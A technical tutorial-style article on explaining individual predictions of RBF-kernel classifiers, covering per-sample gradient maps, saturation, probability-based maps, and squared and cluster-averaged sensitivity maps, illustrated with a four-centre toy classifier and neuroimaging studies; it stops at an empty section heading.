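# Explaining individual predictions of RBF-kernel classifiers: per-sample maps and covariance corrections

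## The classifier, its score and what an explanation map is

A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns new samples to classes. Each sample is a list of numbers called features, such as the voltages at the electrodes of an electroencephalogram (EEG) or the chemical measurements of a wine. With two classes, a classifier of the kind treated here computes a real number, the score f(x), for each sample x. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An explanation map is a list of one number per feature, describing how that feature relates to the score. Scientists often want the map more than the prediction. For example, a researcher who uses brain recordings to predict whether a volunteer was looking at a face usually knows the answer already and wants to learn which sensors carry that information.

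Some classifiers have a single explanation map that holds for every sample, but classifiers with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel do not. They score a new sample by its closeness to training samples. Their response to a feature depends on where the sample lies, so a map that is right for one sample may be wrong for another.

### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds an offset b:

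f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Take f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. Raise x₁ by 0.1 and the score rises by 0.2, whatever x₁ and x₂ were beforehand. The weights (2, −1) therefore describe the classifier at every point, and they form a global map: one explanation map for the whole dataset. (They do depend on units. Measuring x₁ in millimetres instead of metres divides its weight by a thousand, which is one reason why researchers usually rescale features to equal variance first.)

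In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the features are signals from small blocks of brain called voxels. Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012) report in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* that most fMRI experimenters choose linear classifiers because they can inspect the weights directly as a picture of the brain.

The usual way to find the weights is to train a support vector machine (SVM). Each training sample xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The SVM finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, while allowing some samples on the wrong side of the gap with a penalty set by a constant C. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) describes the optimisation, and three of its results matter below. First, the weight vector is a sum of training samples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Second, samples that are correctly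 classified and lie outside the gap, with yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1, have αᵢ = 0 and do not contribute to w. The samples with non-zero αᵢ are called support vectors. Third, optimising over the offset b forces Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the αᵢ have the same total in both classes.

Writing w as a sum of samples also reduces computation. In *Kernel regression for fMRI pattern prediction*, Chu, Ni and colleagues (2011) applied regression methods related to the SVM to sessions of 704 scans, each with 139,264 voxel values. They could solve for one coefficient per scan instead of one per voxel, using only the dot products between pairs of scans.

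### From dot products to the RBF kernel

Substituting the sum for w into the linear score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. The training samples now enter only through dot products with x. A kernel classifier replaces that dot product with another measure of similarity, k(xᵢ, x), and keeps the rest of the formula. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, this replacement is valid whenever k is itself a dot product in some other space, k(x, z) = Φ(x)·Φ(z), where Φ maps each sample into that space, called the feature space. We don't have to compute Φ, as long as it exists.

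The RBF kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel, is

k(x, z) = exp(−γ||x − z||²)

where ||x − z|| is the ordinary distance between the samples. The similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ (gamma). With γ = 0.5 it is 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. Many authors use a width σ instead, with γ = 1/(2σ²). Writing βᵢ for αᵢyᵢ, the score of an RBF classifier is

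f(x) = Σ βᵢ exp(−γ||x − xᵢ||²) + b, with Σ βᵢ = 0

The score at x is like the height of a landscape at that point. Each support vector of the positive class adds a hill centred on itself, and each one of the negative class adds a pit, all with the same width. Far from all the support vectors, the score approaches b. A larger γ makes the hills and pits narrower and the classifier more nonlinear.

The accuracy gained by using an RBF kernel instead of a linear classifier varies widely between datasets. *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (Cotter, Keshet and Srebro, 2011) lists test errors for linear and RBF SVMs on the same data. The error falls from 5.2% to 0.57% on MNIST handwritten digits and from 22.7% to 6.2% on a forest-cover dataset. On the census dataset Adult it falls only from 15.0% to 14.9%, so a linear classifier seems the better choice there because it comes with a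 ready-made explanation map.

RBF classifiers are still in regular use, mostly where data are scarce or the features are already well chosen. In *Explaining the predictions of kernel SVM models for neuroimaging data analysis*, Zhang, Treder and colleagues (2024), who work with EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), observe that SVMs remain popular in neuroimaging because datasets are small, and that researchers often settle for the linear version because they can explain it. A recent example, *Hilbert-domain sub-band feature framework for EEG-based seizure detection*, compares linear and RBF SVMs. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) point to tabular data, where deep networks occasionally struggle, and to chemistry. One of their case studies uses a quantum-chemistry dataset.

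A newer use of RBF-kernel classifiers is as probes, which are small classifiers trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information is there. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, froze networks that turn each event in a particle detector into 512 numbers, then trained a linear and an RBF SVM on those numbers. When sorting events into three groups by number of tracks, the linear probe reached 83.5% accuracy on one trained network and the RBF probe 88.9%. When telling apart three decays of magnesium-20, both probes reached 99.99% on the same type of network, trained on a simpler task from that experiment. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, used an RBF SVM as one of two nonlinear baselines for detecting concepts in the representations of vision models, and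 found that some linear methods did about as well. It is therefore worth checking in each case whether a nonlinear classifier is needed before taking on the harder job of explaining one.

### Why the feature-space weights are no help

An RBF classifier is linear in feature space, with weight vector w = Σ βᵢΦ(xᵢ) and score w·Φ(x) + b. The weights apply to the coordinates of Φ(x) rather than to the input features, so they don't directly show how much each input feature contributes to the score.

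The trouble is what they are weights of. Cotter and colleagues write out a set of coordinates for the feature space by expanding the exponential as a power series. In terms of γ, each coordinate has the form

exp(−γ||x||²) · √((2γ)ᵏ/k!) · (a product of k input features, repeats allowed)

for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. There is a coordinate for x₁x₂, one for x₁²x₇, and infinitely many more. With 100 input features there are 176,851 distinct products of degree three or less, and any given feature appears in 5,151 of them. Even the coordinate for x₇ by itself carries the factor exp(−γ||x||²), which involves all the features at once. No coordinate belongs to a single feature.

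In general, no input has w as its image, so we can't find one to use as the map. Every input's image has length exactly 1, because k(x, x) = 1, while w can have any length. One can search for the input whose image is nearest to w, but that gives only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues run a similar search for a different target, a vector they compute from w and from how the data vary in feature space.

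*Robust Automated Detection of Microstructural White Matter Degeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* describes an RBF-kernel classifier of brain scans. Earlier studies had displayed the weight vector of a linear SVM to see which voxels separated patients from controls. The researchers could not do this with an RBF kernel, so they used an approximate visualisation instead.

### The four-centre classifier

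A small example makes all of this easy to check by hand. The four-centre classifier has two features, γ = 0.5, b = 0 and four support vectors:

| Centre | β |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

The coefficients sum to zero, as SVM training requires. Training an SVM on these four points with C = 1 gives these coefficients, with each αᵢ at its upper limit of 1. Any offset between −0.252 and 0.252 would then do equally well, and b = 0 is the middle of that range. The positive class occupies the two corners where the features have the same sign. No linear classifier can get all four corners right. Its scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do its scores at the other two corners, but the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative.

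The score simplifies nicely. For any centre c, the squared distance is ||x − c||² = ||x||² − 2x·c + 2, since every centre has squared length 2. The factor exp(−γ(||x||² + 2)) is then common to all four terms, which leaves

e^(2γ(x₁+x₂)) + e^(−2γ(x₁+x₂)) − e^(2γ(x₁−x₂)) − e^(−2γ(x₁−x₂))

The first pair is 2cosh(2γ(x₁+x₂)) and the second pair, with its minus signs, is −2cosh(2γ(x₁−x₂)). The identity cosh(p+q) − cosh(p−q) = 2 sinh p sinh q turns the difference into a product:

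f(x) = 4 exp(−γ(||x||² + 2)) sinh(2γx₁) sinh(2γx₂)

Sinh has the same sign as its argument, so the score is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, negative when they have opposite signs, and zero along both axes.

At (1, 1) the formula gives 4e⁻² sinh²(1) = 0.748. Adding up the kernels gives the same number. The centre at (1, 1) contributes 1, the opposite centre contributes e⁻⁴ = 0.018, and the two centres with negative weights contribute −e⁻² = −0.135 each. By symmetry, the score at (1, −1) is −0.748.

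Starting from (1, 1), increasing x₁ to 1.1 raises the score from 0.748 to 0.765, but the same step starting from (1, −1) lowers it from −0.748 to −0.765. No single weight for x₁ can describe both changes.

The feature-space weights are no more helpful. The weight on the coordinate for x₁ alone is zero because the contributions of the four centres cancel, even though the classifier cannot work without x₁. The weight for x₂ alone is zero for the same reason. Only products with odd powers of both features have nonzero weights. The coordinate for x₁x₂ has weight 4/e = 1.472 and contributes 0.541 to the score at (1, 1), and higher products such as x₁³x₂ contribute the rest.

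### Three questions a map may answer

"How a feature bears on the score" can refer to at least three different questions, and people disagree about maps partly because they have different questions in mind.

An explanation map can show how small changes to a sample would move the classifier's score. It does this by listing the sensitivities, which are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to each feature. For the linear classifier f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, the sensitivities are the weights, 2 and −1.

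Another question is how this sample's score divides among its features. The parts should add up to the score, or to its difference from some reference value. At the sample (0, 1), the linear classifier's score is −1, and the natural division gives 0 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. So x₁ contributes nothing, although the score is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. The four-centre classifier has no natural division. At (1, 1), setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero removes the whole score of 0.748, so the two effects add up to twice the score.

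Sensitivity maps and maps that divide up the output also differ on real data, at least for neural networks. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* applied several explanation methods to the same trained networks, which decoded mental states from fMRI. For volunteers viewing faces, most methods picked out the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. Sensitivity maps also highlighted other regions that a standard voxel-by-voxel analysis had linked to the task, including parts of the precuneus. Methods that divide up the network's output left those regions out. This alone is not a reason to prefer sensitivity maps, because the voxel-by-voxel analysis measures where brain activity is associated with the task, regardless of how the network uses that activity.

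The remaining question is which features carry information about the class, which depends on the data as well as the classifier. Mahmoudi and colleagues describe a feature's weight as its relative contribution to successful classification, which conflates this question with how sensitive the classifier is to the feature. Sensitivity and information about the class can differ even in a linear classifier, which may put a large weight on a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps cancel noise in other features.

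Answers to the question about information usually rely on covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over a set of samples, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when neither tendency is stronger. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal.

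If the four centres are treated as a dataset, x₁ and the label both have mean zero, and their products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so their covariance is zero. The same is true of x₂. Each feature on its own therefore gives no information about the class, although the two together determine it. But among the two centres with x₂ = 1, the covariance of x₁ with the label is 1, and in that half of the plane x₁ alone determines the class.

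## Computing the gradient map for one sample

The question about sensitivity is the easiest of the three above to answer for an RBF classifier, because the classifier's score has an exact derivative at every point. The sensitivities at a sample x form its gradient map, ∇f(x). For an RBF classifier, this is a per-sample map, valid only at x.

### The formula

The score is a weighted sum of kernels plus b. Its derivative is the same weighted sum of the kernels' derivatives, and b drops out. Write xⱼ for feature j of the sample and xᵢⱼ for the same feature of support vector i. As xⱼ increases, the squared distance between the two points changes at the rate 2(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ), so the chain rule gives

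∂k(xᵢ, x)/∂xⱼ = 2γ k(xᵢ, x)(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)

Johnson, Laparra and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Methods and their derivatives*, list this derivative alongside those of other common kernels. Multiplying by βᵢ, adding up the support vectors and collecting the features into one vector gives the gradient map:

∇f(x) = 2γ Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(xᵢ − x)

The term xᵢ − x points from the sample to a support vector. Moving the sample towards that support vector raises the score if βᵢ is positive and lowers it if βᵢ is negative. The similarity k weights each term by closeness, so distant support vectors contribute little to the gradient. A support vector exactly at the sample contributes nothing, because xᵢ − x is zero. For a given βᵢ, the contribution is largest at distance 1/√(2γ).

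The computation has four steps:

1. Rescale the sample in the same way as the training data.
2. Compute its similarity k to each support vector.
3. Multiply each arrow xᵢ − x by βᵢ and k.
4. Add up the results and multiply by 2γ.

A fitted SVM already contains everything needed to compute the gradient map. The *SVC* documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn lists the βᵢ under `dual_coef_` and the support vectors under `support_vectors_`. The default γ is 1 / (number of features × variance of the training data), so the user has to calculate it before applying the formula.

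Computing one map takes a single pass over the support vectors, about as much work as computing one score. *Single-Trial Decoding of Scalp EEG under Natural Conditions* (Tuckute, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) used the formula on RBF SVMs trained to tell from EEG whether a volunteer was looking at a picture of something animate or inanimate. Each sample had 1,920 features, from 32 electrodes at 60 time points. The SVM trained on single trials had 9,146 support vectors out of 10,350 training samples, so computing each map requires processing about 17.6 million stored values. A second SVM, trained on averages of 30 trials, had 299 support vectors and needs about a thirtieth of the work. The two were equally accurate on single trials, at 57.4% and 57.5%. Always guessing the larger class would score 56.5%, so these maps describe classifiers that had learned very little.

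Estimating the gradient numerically, by changing each feature slightly in turn, would require computing 1,921 scores per map instead of one pass. It is still a good way to check the code on a few features.

### Gradients of the four-centre classifier

In the four-centre classifier 2γ = 1, so the gradient is just the sum of the weighted arrows. At the sample (0.2, 1) the four centres contribute as follows:

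| Centre | β | Similarity k | Arrow to centre | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0.726 | (0.8, 0) | (0.581, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.066 | (−1.2, −2) | (−0.079, −0.132) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.098 | (0.8, −2) | (−0.079, 0.197) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.487 | (−1.2, 0) | (0.584, 0) |

The total is (1.007, 0.065). Nearly all of it comes from the two closest centres, whose contributions both point right, one toward its centre and the other away from its centre. The score depends on x₁ about fifteen times as strongly as on x₂. This makes sense because the boundary x₁ = 0 is 0.2 away, while x₂ would have to fall by 1 to change the prediction.

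The same sum at other samples gives very different maps:

| Sample | Score | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.748 | (0.234, 0.234) |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.207 | (1.007, 0.065) |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.207 | (0.065, 1.007) |
| (2, 2) | 0.355 | (−0.341, −0.341) |

A gradient predicts the change in score accurately only for small steps. At (1, 1), it predicts that raising x₁ by 0.1 will add 0.023 to the score, but the actual gain is 0.017. With a step of 0.01, the measured slope is 0.228, much closer to the gradient's x₁ component of 0.234. Numerical checks of gradient code are therefore more accurate with small steps.

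### Saturation

Both entries of the map at (2, 2) are negative, as if large values of x₁ and x₂ counted against the positive class. This looks wrong, because the classifier assigns the sample to the positive class and both features are further from the boundary than they are at (1, 1).

Both components of the gradient are negative because the centre at (1, 1) now lies behind the sample, and its contribution of (−0.368, −0.368) outweighs the others. Along the diagonal from the origin, the score rises to a peak of 0.794 near (1.2, 1.2) and then falls towards b, which is 0 here. As a sample moves deeper into its class, the score saturates, meaning that it stops rising and eventually drops, although the prediction stays the same. Beyond the peak, the gradient points back towards the centres. It still describes the score correctly, but it no longer indicates which changes would bring the sample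 closer to the other class. For example, lowering x₁ from 2 to 1.2 moves the sample towards the boundary but raises the score from 0.355 to 0.531.

Bley and colleagues observe the same effect in an RBF SVM trained on two-dimensional data. The score has peaks and pits near the training samples, and the gradient often fails to point towards the decision boundary. A larger γ makes this worse by narrowing the peaks. They remove the saturation by rewriting the SVM as a network with the same decision boundary.

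The size of the gradient does not show whether a sample lies beyond a peak, since it is larger at (2, 2) than at (1, 1). A more reliable check is to compute scores along a straight line from the sample to the nearest training sample of the other class. The score falls all the way from (1, 1) to the centre at (1, −1), but from (2, 2) to the same centre it first rises to about 0.67, which shows that (2, 2) is beyond a peak. A quicker check is to compute the dot product of the gradient with the vector from the sample to that training sample. The result should be negative for a sample predicted positive, but at (2, 2) it is positive.

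Bley and colleagues also tested six kinds of explanation map for RBF SVMs on 11 datasets using pixel-flipping, which removes features in order of claimed importance and measures how soon the prediction changes. Squared gradients came last on nine datasets and first on one. Saturation is probably only part of the reason. Squaring also discards the sign of each entry, and gradients describe the effect of changes much smaller than removing a feature.

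### Gradients of a class probability

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) propose gradients as a general way to explain single predictions, but they differentiate a probability instead of a score. With two classes, their explanation vector is the gradient of p(x), the model's probability that x belongs to the positive class. With more classes, they differentiate the probability that the sample does *not* belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry marks a feature whose increase would weaken the prediction.

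An SVM does not produce a probability, and Baehrens and colleagues point out that the slope of its score has the wrong sign on the far side of a cluster. They therefore approximate the SVM with a model that does produce probabilities, called a Parzen window. They label the training samples with the SVM's own predictions and center a Gaussian of width σ on each one. The estimated probability of a class at x is the sum of that class's Gaussians at x divided by the sum of all the Gaussians at x. They choose the σ that minimizes how often the model's predictions differ from the SVM's labels, and then differentiate the estimated probability. For SVMs they use the definition based on the predicted class, so the signs are reversed for samples predicted positive.

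For the four-centre classifier with σ = 1, which corresponds to γ = 0.5, the positive-class estimate simplifies to

p(x) = ½(1 + tanh x₁ tanh x₂)

Its gradient is (0.160, 0.160) at (1, 1) and (0.034, 0.034) at (2, 2), so the misleading signs are gone. The SVM score decays with distance from all the centres, but the Parzen estimate does not, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator decay together.

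The drawback is that the map now depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, the gradient at (1, 1) shrinks to (0.0027, 0.0027), about a sixtieth of its former size. The imitation still assigns every point to the same class as before, so we can't choose between the two widths by checking agreement with the SVM's labels. In the preprint of the same paper, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) show this problem on a two-dimensional SVM. The width that best matched the labels, 0.00069, gave gradients of zero inside the class regions. A width of 0.1 gave useful gradients pointing towards the other class, and a width of 1 made some of them point the wrong way. The method also does not use the SVM's score, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical maps.

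Baehrens and colleagues tried the Parzen method on handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained an RBF SVM on 47 twos and 53 eights, and it made 5% errors on 100 test digits. The Parzen imitation of the SVM gave different labels to 2% of the test digits. The researchers then changed each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, towards the other class. Many training twos turned into eights as the missing strokes appeared, and some also had to lose strokes. One "two" was a dash included by mistake, and its map still showed sensible strokes to add and remove. Some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights. The maps were less distinct on test digits. The researchers judged the maps and the altered digits by eye, so the experiment illustrates the method more than it tests it.

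Their chemistry experiment is better evidence, although it uses a Gaussian process classifier with an RBF kernel, a kernel model that outputs a probability directly, rather than an SVM or the Parzen estimate. The classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. The researchers trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations, nine had mostly positive gradients. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, occurred in very few compounds. All five substructures known to counteract mutagenicity had mostly negative gradients.

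Epoxides, which are rings of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, usually make a compound mutagenic. The gradient for epoxides was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained one, but slightly negative for almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. A linear classifier could not have shown this difference, because it has only one weight for epoxides. The gradient is still only a guide here, because it describes the effect of a very small change, and a chemist can only add whole epoxide groups.

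The gradient can be zero at a sample even when the features matter. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbours. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability peaks, so the explanation vector is zero. They suggest using the second derivatives instead, which show the line along which the probability changes fastest but not which way to move along it. In the four-centre classifier, the score's gradient is zero at the peak near (1.2, 1.2). The second derivative there is −1.14 for each feature, so both features matter equally and any small move lowers the score.

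### Score, probability or logarithm

Converting an SVM's score into a probability with a fitted curve does not repair a saturated map. scikit-learn uses the name calibrator for such a curve. A common choice is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(af + c))), with a positive. The chain rule then gives three possible maps:

- for the probability, a·p(1 − p)∇f
- for its logarithm, a(1 − p)∇f
- for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a∇f

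All three point in the same direction as the score's gradient, so they rank a sample's features identically. They differ only in length, which matters when comparing samples. At p = 0.99, the gradients of p and log p are both about a hundredth as long as a∇f. At p = 0.01, the gradient of p is just as short, but the gradient of log p is almost as long as a∇f. Using log p therefore shrinks the map for confident positive predictions but not for confident negative ones.

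Johnson and colleagues apply a similar curve, tanh, to an SVM's score. Its derivative, 1 − tanh²(f), acts as a mask that suppresses the gradient where the score is far from zero, leaving mainly the regions along the boundary. With saturation, a sample far from the training data can also have a small score. In the four-centre classifier, the mask multiplies the gradient by 0.60 at (1, 1) and by 0.88 at (2, 2), so it preserves more of the misleading map.

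The Gaussian process classifier is different because its probability depends on both the score and the model's uncertainty, whose gradient can change the direction of the map. Even so, Baehrens and colleagues found explanation vectors pointing the wrong way at the edge of the training data, though these were too short to see on their plot.

For an SVM, the score seems the best default because it needs no extra fitting and the other maps can be recovered from it. According to scikit-learn, the SVM's built-in probabilities may be inconsistent with its predictions, and the library has deprecated them in favour of a separate calibrator.

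### Undoing feature scaling

Standardising the features before training replaces each xⱼ with zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ, where mⱼ and sⱼ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. The formula then gives derivatives with respect to zⱼ, and dividing each entry by sⱼ converts them to the change in score per original unit. If the four-centre features were standardised values with standard deviations of 1 and 10 in the original units, this division would change the map at (1, 1) from (0.234, 0.234) to (0.234, 0.0234).

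Both versions are correct, but they can rank the features differently. The standardised map compares changes of one standard deviation, which is usually more sensible when the features have different units, such as acidity and sugar content. The map in original units suits questions about a specific physical change.

Some scaling depends on the sample itself. Tuckute and colleagues standardised each EEG trial using the mean and standard deviation of that trial's own values. Changing one voltage then changes every scaled feature, so dividing by s is not enough. If gⱼ is the gradient with respect to zⱼ, the derivative in original units is

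∂f/∂xⱼ = (gⱼ − mean(g) − zⱼ · mean(g·z))/s

where both means run over all the features of the trial and g·z multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries of this map always add up to zero, because adding the same voltage to every feature leaves the scaled trial unchanged.

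## Deciding whether one map can serve the whole dataset

A dataset of 500 samples has 500 gradient maps, but most researchers want far fewer. A neuroscientist who decodes brain scans, for example, usually wants a single map of the brain. Averaging the per-sample maps works if they are alike, but if they differ, the average may be wrong for every sample.

### Signs that cancel

The mean gradient over N samples has this entry for feature j:

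sⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(xₙ)/∂xⱼ

Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, call this a signed sensitivity map. For the four-centre classifier, the gradients at the four centres are:

| Sample | Class | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | (0.234, 0.234) |
| (−1, −1) | positive | (−0.234, −0.234) |
| (1, −1) | negative | (−0.234, 0.234) |
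| (−1, 1) | negative | (0.234, −0.234) |

The mean of these gradients is exactly (0, 0), which suggests that neither feature matters, although the classifier needs both. Averaging within each class doesn't help, because the gradients at the two positive centres cancel, as do those at the two negative centres. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because the score is the same at x and −x. The gradients at those two points are therefore always opposite, so any dataset that is symmetric about the origin has a mean gradient of zero.

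Partial cancellation is harder to notice than a map of zeros. If we add the sample (0.2, 1), whose gradient is (1.007, 0.065), the mean over the five samples becomes (0.201, 0.013). This mean comes entirely from the new sample, because the other four gradients cancel out, but it looks like the map of a classifier that relies on x₁ and almost ignores x₂.

### Squaring before averaging

The usual remedy is to square each derivative first:

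sⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (∂f(xₙ)/∂xⱼ)²

Averaging squared derivatives prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. Over the four centres, the resulting map is (0.055, 0.055), which correctly gives the two features equal weight. Johnson and colleagues define the sensitivity map as this expected squared derivative and use it to rank features.

A feature's entry in the squared map is the mean of its squared derivatives, which equals the square of the mean derivative plus the variance. The entry therefore combines the feature's consistent effect with the variation in its effect between samples. All of the 0.055 at the four centres comes from variation, whereas a linear classifier has no variation because its derivatives are the same everywhere. Both maps are worth computing because together they show how consistent a feature's effect is. The square of the signed entry divided by the squared entry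 ranges from 0, when the derivatives cancel completely, to 1, when the derivative is the same everywhere.

The squared map has no signs, so it cannot show whether raising a feature favours one class or the other. It also hides differences between samples. At (0.2, 1) the score is about 15 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, and at (1, 0.2) the reverse is true. The squared map over these two samples is (0.509, 0.509), so the features again look equally important, although they are not equally important at either sample.

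Squaring also gives more weight to samples where the score is steep. Over the four centres and (0.2, 1), the squared map is (0.247, 0.045). Feature x₁ looks 5.5 times as important as x₂, although the two matter equally at four of the five samples. Averaging absolute values instead would reduce the ratio to about 2.

A low value in the squared map is more informative than a high one. The value is low only if the derivative is small at nearly every sample, which means the classifier responds little to small changes in that feature at those samples.

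### From brain scans to kernel models

Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002) introduced the squared map to neuroimaging in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*. They were studying how well a Gaussian classifier predicts the experimental condition from scans made with radioactive water, and they presented the sensitivity map as a general way to extract a brain map from a statistical model. They differentiated the logarithm of the class probability rather than a score.

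Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, a conference poster, proposed the same map for kernel classifiers. Their version averages over both possible labels of each sample, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose f is the log-odds and p the probability of the positive class. The squared derivative of the log-probability is (1 − p)²(∂f/∂xⱼ)² for a positive label and p²(∂f/∂xⱼ)² for a negative one. Weighting these by p and 1 − p and adding them gives

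p(1 − p)(∂f/∂xⱼ)²

For equal slopes of f, a sample on the decision boundary therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

The poster includes a simulation that closely resembles the four-centre problem. Each artificial image had four regions, A, B, C and D. A, B and D were each randomly −1 or 1, and C was the product of A and the brain state, which was also −1 or 1. The brain state is therefore the product of A and C, just as the class in the four-centre classifier is the sign of x₁x₂. With added noise, a nonlinear SVM reached 90% accuracy and a linear SVM reached 50%, the chance level. A signed average would be a poor choice for such a classifier because the effect of A reverses when C changes sign.

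The same poster shows that accurate classifiers can have unreliable maps. Three Gaussian-kernel classifiers were trained to distinguish left from right finger tapping in fMRI scans of eight people. Reproducibility here is the correlation between maps from classifiers trained on separate groups of people.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Map reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 99.1% | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 0.89 |
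| Relevance vector machine | 98.0% | 0.44 |

The relevance vector machine is a kernel classifier that keeps very few training samples. Here it kept three on average, while the SVM kept 64 of 80. Its map probably changed so much from one group to the other because it relied on so few samples.

In the full paper of the same title, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011) applied the sensitivity map to kernel logistic regression, the SVM and the kernel Fisher discriminant. They used fMRI scans of people viewing visual stimuli and found that linear models did worse under some ways of grouping the scans into classes.

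With more than two classes, each class has its own score and can have its own sensitivity map. Jenssen, Kloft and colleagues (2012), in *A Scatter-Based Prototype Framework and Multi-Class Extension of Support Vector Machines*, computed one map per class and one overall. For an RBF classifier of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, the most sensitive pixels in the overall map were mainly where the strokes of 0 and 1 fall, and pixels near the edge of the image mattered little. Even a separate map for the digit 8 averages over all the different ways of writing it.

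### Averaging within clusters

Rasmussen and colleagues tried to keep the signs without the cancellation by averaging only over samples with similar gradients. Their 2012 paper describes four procedures, all using the gradient of the log-probability of a class. The last column of the table shows what each procedure would give for the four centres if it used the gradient of the score instead.

| Procedure | What it averages | Four-centre result |
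|---|---|---|
| I | Squared gradients for every class's probability, over all samples | Equal weights |
| II | Squared gradients for each class's probability, over that class's own samples | Equal weights |
| III | Signed gradients for one class's probability, over the samples of another class | Zero |
| IV | As III, but separately for each cluster of samples | One map for (1, −1), the opposite map for (−1, 1) |

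Kjems and colleagues used Procedure II. Procedure III is more specific and shows how the samples of one class should change to look more like another class. For the two negative centres, the change depends on the sample. Moving (1, −1) towards the positive class means lowering x₁ and raising x₂, while (−1, 1) needs the reverse. Procedure IV keeps these two changes separate.

The clustering uses both the position of a sample and its gradient:

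1. Scale the sample and its gradient to length 1 each, and join them into one list with twice as many entries as there are features.
2. Reduce these lists to a few numbers each with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The researchers kept two, a choice they describe as heuristic.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters, choosing the number of clusters by how well the mixture predicts held-out samples.
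4. For each cluster, average the gradients, weighting each sample by its probability of belonging to the cluster.

Their formula in the last step divides by the number of samples in the class rather than the total weight of the cluster. A small cluster therefore gets a shorter map, which matters only when comparing map lengths.

The test data came from six people in an fMRI scanner. They saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, on the right half, on both halves or on neither, with 12 blocks of each condition. The researchers averaged the scans within each block and used all 75,257 voxels. Their classifier, a kernel Fisher discriminant with an RBF kernel, finds the directions in feature space that best separate the classes relative to the overall spread, then assigns class probabilities.

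In the first task, the four conditions were four classes. In the second, "neither" and "both" formed one class and "left" and "right" the other. Each side of the visual field activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain, so the class in the second task depends on whether the two sides of the cortex are in the same state. The second task therefore has the four-centre arrangement again, with the two halves of the visual cortex as the two features.

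To check the maps, the researchers split the six people into two groups of three, trained a classifier on each group and correlated the two resulting maps. They did this for all ten possible splits. Accuracy, measured as the average probability given to the correct class for people outside the training group, was 0.923 in the first task and 0.905 in the second. The reproducibility of the maps was as follows:

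| Map | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, all samples (I) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Squared, one class's samples | – | 0.76 and 0.78 |
| Signed, one class's samples (III) | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Signed, by cluster (IV) | – | 0.53 to 0.61 |

In the first task, signed maps worked well without clustering. The map for turning "right" scans into "left" ones showed, as expected, that the signal should decrease in the left visual cortex and increase in the right. In the second task, the same procedure's score dropped to 0.36, which the researchers attribute to cancellation.

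The squared map was equally reproducible and looked similar in both tasks, with the visual cortex standing out. So it located the relevant region but did not show that the classifier used that region in a completely different way in each task.

The procedure found two clusters in each class that matched the original conditions almost perfectly, although it had no access to those labels. In one cluster, for instance, the average weight was 0.986 for "right" scans and 0.004 for "left" scans. The cluster maps also resembled maps from the first task, where the classifier had all four labels.

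This is good evidence that clustering can recover signs lost in an average, but the conditions were favourable. The classes contained two distinct groups by design, and the signals came from a large and well-known part of the brain. The cluster maps were clearly less reproducible than the squared ones, probably in part because each cluster map is based on about half of a class's samples. The researchers call for tests on more datasets.

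### Selecting maps instead of averaging them

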